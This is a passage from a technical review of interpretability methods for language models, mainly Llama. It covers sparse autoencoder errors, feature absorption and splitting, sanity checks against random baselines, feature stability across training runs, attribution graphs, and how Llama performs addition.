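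They then checked whether the two parts of the error differ, and found modest differences. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and the labels for their features scored about five percentage points lower. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not harmless noise. A slower search for the best coefficients cut the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part, so the SAE's quick, one-pass encoder is not the main cause of that part.

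Nobody knows the main cause of the error. Engels and colleagues suggest that activations may have a dense component, spread over so many directions that no short list of features can reproduce it. Gao and colleagues had suspected something similar when they needed a constant term to describe how the error of their SAEs fell with width. In a control experiment on random noise, the error fell much more slowly with width than on activations from GPT-2 small.

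A later experiment supports the idea that much of the predictable error consists of missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text. On clinical text, these SAEs left a smaller error than Google's general-purpose SAEs, and a linear formula could predict less of that error. The narrower training data apparently let them learn medical features that the general-purpose SAEs had missed, but it did not remove the unpredictable part of the error.

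### When a feature stays silent

A wider dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B for words beginning with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. This split is harmless because anyone who finds both features can combine them.

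Other splits may not match any distinction in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Makelov and colleagues generated artificial data with only two true features, and that a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features achieved a lower training loss than the best two-feature dictionary. Splitting can also hide structure. Llama 3 8B represents the days of the week and the months in circles. An SAE that describes a circle with single directions has to cover it piece by piece, and none of the resulting features shows that Sunday is next to Monday.

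Absorption is a worse problem. Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, then asked it for the first letter of a word. In an SAE for layer 3 with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6,510 appeared to detect words that start with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81 and activated on most such words, but it did not activate on "short". The model could still spell the word, and a linear probe on the same activation correctly classified it as starting with S.

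Feature 1,085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction overlaps with the probe's by only 0.12, about a fifth of the overlap for the main feature, 6,510. But feature 1,085 was about five times as strong on this token, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6,510 usually does.

When the researchers ablated feature 1,085, the feature for "short", the score for the letter S fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters. Ablating any other feature changed the score by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1,085 and repeated the ablation, it no longer had a significant effect. The feature had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

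The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for every word that starts with S, and the second is 1 only for "short". The activation is then (1, 0) for "sun" and (1, 1) for "short". If the dictionary's features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both must be active to describe "short". If they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the second is enough, but the encoder has to keep the first one off for "short". Encoder weights of (1, −1) for the first feature do this, because they give it a score of 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

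Both dictionaries reproduce both activations perfectly. If "short" makes up 5% of the tokens and other words with S make up 20%, the first dictionary uses an average of 0.30 active features per token and the second uses 0.25. Training therefore favours the second, even though its first feature means "starts with S, except for 'short'". Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this kind of dictionary. When they let the strength of the broader concept vary, its feature sometimes stayed weakly active, with a coefficient of 0.22 instead of 1.

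Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Most were for Gemma 2 2B, but the researchers also trained some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, which is much smaller than the models with public dictionaries from Goodfire and OpenMOSS. In the Gemma SAEs, the average rate reached about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly. This figure depends on hand-chosen thresholds and applies only to first letters. The researchers consider it an underestimate because their measure ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, so widening a dictionary to reduce reconstruction error can make absorption worse.

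McGrath and colleagues asked whether absorption affects the letter and speech-sound features in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, but did not test it. The mechanism isn't specific to spelling. For instance, a feature labelled "deception" might not activate on false praise if the SAE had a separate feature for flattery.

Rewording a text can also turn off a feature. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active in TopK SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2. Common features nearly always did. Rare ones stayed active 64.5% of the time when the SAE kept 32 features and only 49.7% when it kept 128, even though keeping 128 improved reconstruction. Rare features were often close to the cut-off, where a small change in wording was enough for others to outrank them. Some of these features may respond to specific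 wording, in which case they should turn off when a paraphrase changes it. The released *Llama Scope* SAEs compare each feature's score with a threshold instead of ranking the features against one another, but a borderline feature can still drop below the threshold.

An inactive feature therefore does not show that its concept is absent from the activation. Before claiming that a concept is absent, a researcher should at least train a probe on the original activation. In the case of "short", a probe would have detected what the feature missed.

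### One layer and one kind of text

Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B covers only layer 50 of the model's 80 layers. Its features may reflect information from any earlier layer, but they cannot show which layer added that information, how attention moved it between tokens, or what the later layers, more than a third of the total, do with it.

The first-letter experiments show why the choice of layer matters. By layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing features at the word itself has little effect on the answer. The best layer also depends on the purpose. McGrath and colleagues expect narrow, very sparse SAEs near the middle of a model to work best for steering, and wider ones near the beginning or end to work best for classification.

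An SAE can also miss features because of the data it was trained on. Goodfire used only chats, while *Llama Scope* used mostly web text. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE trained on chats from a Qwen model had a feature for refusing requests, but one trained on general text did not. A researcher who relied on the second SAE could have concluded that the model had no clear representation of refusal.

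Rare concepts are likely to be missing from any dictionary, because a feature reduces the training loss only when its concept appears. A concept found on one token in ten million appears about 50 times in 500 million tokens of training data, so leaving it out barely raises an SAE's loss. Engels and colleagues cite evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet that the frequency of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in text predicted which of them an SAE would learn. SAEs also recover common features better than rare ones in tests on artificial data.

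The third gap is the set of features that Goodfire withheld. The 3.5% it removed from the 70B SAE would be about 2,300 features. Goodfire does not count dead features separately in this share or in the 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, so outsiders cannot tell how many working features are missing. If someone searches the public 70B SAE for violent crime and finds nothing, possible explanations include that the feature is badly labeled, that Llama does not represent the concept in this way, that the SAE did not learn it, or that Goodfire removed it.

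### Longer texts and modified models

Researchers often use an SAE on texts or models that differ from those it was trained on. OpenMOSS trained the *Llama Scope* SAEs on texts of up to 1,024 tokens and tested two of them, at layer 15, on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. These increases are small, but Llama 3.1 accepts texts 16 times as long as the test documents.

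OpenMOSS also tested its base-model SAEs on the chat version of the model, using about 4,000 real conversations. L0 and the increase in loss stayed close to normal in every layer except the last. With the wider layer 15 SAE, the loss rose by 0.090 nats, compared with 0.162 for the base model. *Llama Scope* does not conclude that the SAE fits the chat model better, because predicting chats may be less sensitive to errors. Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) found that how well SAEs transfer from a base model to its chat version depends on the model.

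Other changes to a model can reduce an SAE's accuracy more. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's SAEs to Gemma models after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the resources needed to run it. For Gemma 2 2B, removing the smallest half of the weights doubled the unexplained share of the variance from 0.267 to 0.533. Removing 30% of the weights with a method called Wanda raised it only to 0.283. Pruning is different from fine-tuning, but these results show that an SAE can be much less accurate on a modified model than on the original. A researcher who reuses an SAE can check its accuracy by measuring the explained variance again on the modified model.

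Models that also accept images are a harder case. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) started from SAEs for a base language model and trained them further on a Llama model that processes images. The error quickly fell almost to zero on text but stayed higher on image tokens.

Reconstructions that work well on one task can fail on another. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs for a vision-language model, mainly on image captions, and these SAEs recovered about as much of the loss as SAEs for text-only models do. On multiple-choice questions about images, replacing only the image tokens with reconstructions slightly reduced the model's accuracy. When the text tokens were replaced as well, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

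## Do the features belong to the model or to the method?

An SAE will produce a dictionary from any set of activations, including random noise. Its features may be concepts that the language model uses, patterns in the model's input text, or products of the flexibility of a method with tens of thousands of adjustable directions. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a good reconstruction or labelling score unless they know what score the method gets when there are no such concepts to find.

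### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations so that they would know the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20. Nobody can match the settings to the truth like this for a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

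When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3. JumpReLU SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once) also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance.

Real concepts differ in how often they occur, so a second version had features that appeared in anywhere from one activation in 16 to one in about 316,000. Although all four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

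The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. In this data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE that finds only those can explain much of the variance. Any other variance it explains has to come from directions that don't closely match any true feature.

This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features, but the artificial problem may be harder than the real one. In 100 dimensions, 20 active features produce noise of about 0.45 against a signal of 1, compared with about 0.1 for a few dozen features in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. But features in real models are correlated, and Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make recovery harder. TopK's success also depends on its settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4%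 to 23.4% when it kept 50 features active instead of 20.

### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: the features' directions are random and never change, so the SAE learns only when to activate them.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
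- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change, so the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ordinary SAEs had little or no advantage over the best handicapped version on the usual tests. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 against 0.87 on a test of automatic labels and 0.72 against 0.69 in probing with a single feature, but 0.72 against 0.73 on an editing test. If these tests reward an SAE for finding the model's own features, the ordinary SAEs should have won easily.

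Each pair of numbers uses the handicapped version that did best on that test. The version with a frozen decoder did best at probing but scored only about 0.55 on editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7, which makes sense because a label describes when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. The versions with good labels had trainable encoders. Their results show that an accurate label is weak evidence that the feature's direction reflects anything in the model.

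The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. That is still well above the frozen decoder's score, so a small learned part seems to account for much of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a sign that SAEs slightly adjust random directions without discovering new ones, but SAEs may be discovering features through these adjustments.

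They repeated the experiment on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features and an L0 of 160. These are the results for BatchTopK:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature (guessing = 0.5) | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

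The near tie in editing scores means little, because the test hardly works here. It replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, to change the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language. The score is the average of how often the intended change happens and how often everything else stays the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never make the intended change but would always leave everything else the same. One JumpReLU SAE in this experiment reproduced none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The ordinary SAE scored 0.533, which is not much better than no edit at all.

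Across the Gemma and Llama experiments, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than handicapped ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore does help, and the other comparisons do not show that the versions are equally good, because each SAE had only three runs. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend reporting the handicapped versions' scores next to those of any new SAE.

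### SAEs for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed the learning from the language model rather than from the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained SAEs on the residual streams of the original and randomised models, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE.

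The trained and randomised versions of the largest model got similar scores on the fuzzing test of labels, while the gap was wider for the smaller models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and those scores were close to chance.

The control suggests where the good labels come from. An untrained network still gives the word "river" a consistent starting vector, and random layers may preserve that information. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a short list of active features and the columns of D are their directions. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same features are active. An SAE could therefore find a "river" feature, with an accurate label, in a network that has learned nothing about rivers. (Real layers are not this simple,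 and Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers may even make activations look sparser.)

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, while most features in randomised models continued to respond to one token or a handful. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the label scores, and Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail to find anything learned. A Llama feature that responds to many ways of expressing an idea is better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word, even if both labels are equally accurate.

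### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE's weights start as random numbers. If its features belong to the model, a second SAE with different starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

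Two SAEs with 131,072 features each, trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42%. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia instead of two, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with wider dictionaries or more active features. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty. Earlier studies of such SAEs on GPT-2, with fewer features, had found that over 90% were shared.

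Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Features that more SAEs shared had better labels on average, but many interpretable features appeared in only one SAE. A search of one public Llama dictionary might therefore miss a feature that a dictionary with a different random start would contain.

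These results are about the features themselves, unlike the label scores for untrained models. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

But the 0.7 threshold may exaggerate the disagreement. Three arrows along the axes of a room, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), can describe any position in it. So can (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which are also at right angles to one another. No arrow in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any arrow in the other, so the test would find no shared features, although both sets cover the same space. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found something similar in SAEs. The features that changed between runs contributed little to reconstruction and lay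 in small groups of dimensions that did recur. In those cases, the space may belong to the model while the individual features depend on chance.

### Is there a right size?

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size gives a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They call such features canonical units.

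One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add features to it from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing something. If it gets worse, the added feature repeats information the smaller SAE already had. In an SAE for GPT-2 small with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Features like these, including one that was active on "make sure", tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction.

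"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. This "meta-SAE" described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

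The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn features that combine concepts the model represents separately. Suppose a model has separate representations for three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, but an SAE with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty therefore favours a "blue square" feature in the larger SAE, even if the model has no such concept.

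Leask and colleagues showed convincingly that small dictionaries are incomplete. Their evidence that features are not atomic is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and being able to split a direction does not show that the model treats it as a combination. They were unsure whether canonical units exist, in SAEs or elsewhere, and advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

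### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that canonical units may exist even though SAEs are unstable. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M atoms, and that these atoms do not overlap too much. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations and strengths, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M features would need at least 2K of them for some activations.

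This result differs from the blue square example, where one of nine combined features could replace two active separate ones, because the strengths of blue and square can vary. A combined feature pointing along (1, 1) can describe an activation with equal amounts of blue and square, such as (2, 2), but not (1, 2). If the amounts vary independently, the combined feature is no longer enough, and the separate features work better. Whether the amounts vary enough in a real model is an empirical question.

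Nobody can train an SAE with exactly the right number of features, since M is unknown and probably huge. A second theorem therefore concerns SAEs that are too small. It guarantees that an SAE with m features recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

Here p_i is how often atom i occurs, T(m) is the total frequency of all atoms rarer than the m-th most common one, and C is a constant. So a small SAE should find the most common atoms, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. But if an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, an SAE with 4,096 features is guaranteed to recover only about 64 atoms, up to a constant factor. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

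The theory makes predictions that could have failed, and Peng and colleagues tested them on Gemini Embedding 2 and on Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which is derived from a Llama model. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, and increased the number of active features with SAE size, from 32 to 128.

About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. Directions from principal component analysis, which does not aim for sparsity, matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in almost none, so similar training text probably doesn't fully explain the matches between SAE features.

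Their most surprising prediction was that broad features that split in larger dictionaries should come back in even larger ones. In the Gemini model, an SAE with 512 features had a feature for words starting with "a", which was active on 96% of the test words starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature had taken over. With 131,072 features, the figure was back to 95%, even though the "ab" feature was still there. But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest one, which suggests that such splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active features.

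This could also explain the Einstein result. Leask and colleagues kept L0 between 35 and 44 for all their GPT-2 dictionaries, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. According to Peng and colleagues, large SAEs with too few active features learn combinations instead of atoms. If they are right, the wider *Llama Scope* dictionaries, with about 50 active features, may have the same problem. But allowing more active features is not a safe fix, because Paulo and Belrose found that it made features less reproducible.

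### Why the overlap figures differ

Ghosh and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in the same month as the atomic theory paper. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. After 25 million tokens, reconstruction was often close to its final quality, but the features were not yet close to their final form. With BatchTopK on Gemma, the share of features that matched the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

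The studies are hard to compare directly because they changed different things and counted matches differently:

| Study | Model | What differed between the SAEs | Similarity of 0.7 required for | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, one MLP | Random start | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 50 or 500 million tokens (BatchTopK) | Encoder and decoder | 29% |
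| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Size, from 4,096 features upwards | Decoder | 69% and 73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Training text | Decoder | 26–59% |

Peng and colleagues used the most lenient rule, since they did not require the encoder weights to match. A more lenient rule can greatly increase agreement. When Ghosh and colleagues required only that the encoder and decoder choose the same partner, however dissimilar, agreement for BatchTopK at 50 million tokens was 83% instead of 29%. That rule is too loose, since it paired a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues, the feature also has the same number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights, so some of the agreement is probably left over from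 the start of training.

The figure of about 70% also comes from small dictionaries. These mostly contain common features, which were more stable in every study that looked at frequency. The 70% amounts to roughly 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. When Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, with 16,384 features each, their results were in the same range as Paulo and Belrose's.

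Even the trend with size is less of a contradiction than it seems. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared proportion of features falls as dictionaries grow, and concluded that SAEs diverge. But the number of stable features can rise while their share falls, and the theorem of Peng and colleagues guarantees no more than that. For example, 42% of 32,768 features is about 13,800, while 30% of 131,072 is about 39,300, though these figures are for different models and only illustrate the point.

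They disagree about the rest of the dictionary. In the atomic theory, unstable features are mixtures that will separate into atoms in a larger SAE with the right sparsity. Paulo and Belrose see them as one of many equally good ways to divide up the same space. Ghosh and colleagues show that the optimistic view, in which more data leads to the same features, requires that the best possible dictionary be unique and that training find it. The atomic theory gives conditions for uniqueness but assumes that training gets close to the best solution. Korznikov and colleagues built true features into artificial data, and three of four SAE designs still missed most of them.

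Recurring features could also come from the text rather than from what the model has learned, as the untrained Pythia models show. Repeating the size and data comparisons on a randomised embedding model would show how much of the overlap remains. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their theory next on the residual stream. For Llama 3.1 8B, researchers could start by comparing the two sizes of *Llama Scope* dictionaries, or Goodfire's SAE with Arditi's for the same layer.

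## Can the tools show how a model computes an answer?

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The model represents the months as points on a circle, with December next to January, but it doesn't find the answer by going halfway round the circle.

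They located the result in a few dimensions of the residual stream at the last token, then copied those values from one prompt to another. When they copied from an addition problem such as "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama named the month that matched the sum about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they copied from months questions into addition problems, it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high as correct, and never answered with a month. The result appears at layer 18, but a probe could not find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

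A probe can find the circle at the word "August", but the model doesn't calculate with it. Most of the tools described so far show what a model represents, and researchers need different evidence to show how the model uses those representations.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the decoder directions of SAE features with the output vocabulary and picked out features that favour a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust". In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing such a feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a different feature of the same size changed the same token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13. In Llama, almost no features in the earliest layers pass this test, while over half of those in the last layer do. The method therefore explains the end of a computation much better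 than the steps in the middle.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To follow the middle steps, researchers need to know how features in one layer affect features in later ones. The MLPs make these effects hard to trace because their neurons do not respond in proportion to their input. An SAE trained on an MLP's output shows which features are in that output, but not which parts of the input produced them.

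Transcoders help show how a model computes an answer. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses only a few features at a time, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each feature's encoder weights show what it reads from the residual stream, and its decoder direction shows what it writes back. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which map how the tokens of a prompt lead to a particular output. In their version, one feature can write to several later layers. Other researchers have adapted the method to use a separate transcoder for each layer.

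A researcher builds a graph for one prompt at a time:

1. She runs the prompt through the model and records which transcoder features are active at each layer and token, and how strongly.
2. She records each transcoder's error, y − ŷ, and adds it back, so that the model with transcoders gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. She freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values for this prompt. Everything between two features is now linear.
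4. She calculates how much each token embedding, feature and error contributes to every later feature and to the output tokens.
5. She deletes the weak connections and groups the remaining features by what they seem to do.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the fourth step. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the coefficient of s. The weight w comes from multiplying the decoder direction of s, the frozen part of the network in between and the encoder weights of t.

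Suppose feature s has a coefficient of 2 and writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8), feature t reads with weights (1, 0.5), and nothing changes the vector on the way. Then w is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and s contributes 2 × 1 = 2. If another feature contributes −0.5 and an earlier transcoder's error contributes 0.5, the three contributions add up to 2. Ignoring signs, a sixth of the influence on t comes from the error, and the graph shows the strength of that influence but not what it represents.

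Because the errors are added back, the graph always leads to the model's actual answer, even if the features explain very little of it. Researchers therefore report a replacement score, the share of the influence from input to output that passes only through features. There seems to be no published score for a Llama model, so we don't know how much of a typical Llama graph is error. The error may not be small, given the loss described earlier from inserting several SAEs at once.

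Because the method freezes attention, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". The graphs are also large. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced Gemma 2 2B while it wrote code, allowed up to 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. Someone then has to interpret the features, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of the grouping.

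Anyone can make these graphs with the open-source program circuit-tracer, and Neuronpedia displays them for selected models. Much of the work uses Gemma. The most informative result for Llama comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. In graphs for Llama 3.2 1B, such features made up about 38% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. The figure was at least 40% for every other transcoder tested.

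### How Llama adds

Addition is a good test case because researchers can generate thousands of problems with known answers. They have described Llama's method in two ways that sound incompatible.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B solves problems such as "226 − 68 =" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The model treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it must produce the whole answer at once. The researchers replaced the activation of one attention head or MLP at a time with its value from a different problem and measured how much the answer shifted. They used the results to identify a circuit, the set of connected internal parts that produce a behaviour. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from about layer 16 onwards produce the answer.

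Keeping only the circuit and setting everything else to its average preserved 96% of the right answer's score, where 0% means every part is averaged and 100% is the full model. This figure covers all four basic arithmetic operations, but only problems that Llama normally gets right. Within each of the later MLPs, about 200 of the 14,336 neurons were enough.

Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One in layer 24 is active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those numbers. Others are active when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises those from 140 to 165 and a third raises those ending in 8, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

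An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule. To test whether the model relies on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on the problems that rule applies to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and the effect on other problems was smaller. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply to it. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that Llama uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm.

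The rules explain Llama's mistakes less well. Problems it got wrong matched more neurons on average than problems it got right, and the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker for the problems it got wrong.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes something much closer to an algorithm. In this account, a model represents a number by its position on four clock faces, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours, and on a straight line that tracks its size. Together these form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each clock. On the clock with 10 hours, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The sum is 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144, the position of 4, the last digit of 14. The other clocks help determine the rest of the answer.

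Most of Kantamneni and Tegmark's detailed evidence comes from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. They gave it a problem and replaced its activation for the first number with one that the helix formula produced for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the altered problem by 7.21. The model's real activation for the different number raised it by 8.34, and a standard reconstruction with as many dimensions raised it by 6.13. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 98% of the problems, also represents the numbers in the question as a helix. But a helix for the answer accounted for less of its behaviour, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it probably uses a modified method.

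Feucht and colleagues later supplied much of the missing evidence for Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to the dimensions containing the sum. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the layer's other 14,308 neurons instead cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the clock with the same period. Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Removing just the two neurons that distinguish odd from even shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours.

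How the neurons combine two angles is less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that models use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not isolate this step. Llama's neurons could calculate these products because each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. For the months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from each number, which fits the idea. On plain addition, however, both values depend on both numbers.

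The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires for even results has a period of 2, and one that fires for results ending in 8 has a period of 10. Over a limited range of numbers, a neuron with a long period can appear to respond mainly to results between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models have periodic features, but consider them only part of the mechanism. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also tries to connect the two views, with a layer-by-layer account of Llama 3 8B.

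They still disagree about whether the neurons calculate the answer jointly or each contribute to it independently. The evidence for layer 18 favours a joint calculation, because the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to the right position on their clock. But the 86% figure comes from a test that left every other layer intact, and Nikankin and colleagues studied larger numbers, more operations and all the later layers. Llama may calculate the sum with clocks and then use simpler rules to turn it into a token, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not study.

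### Edits that open an unused path

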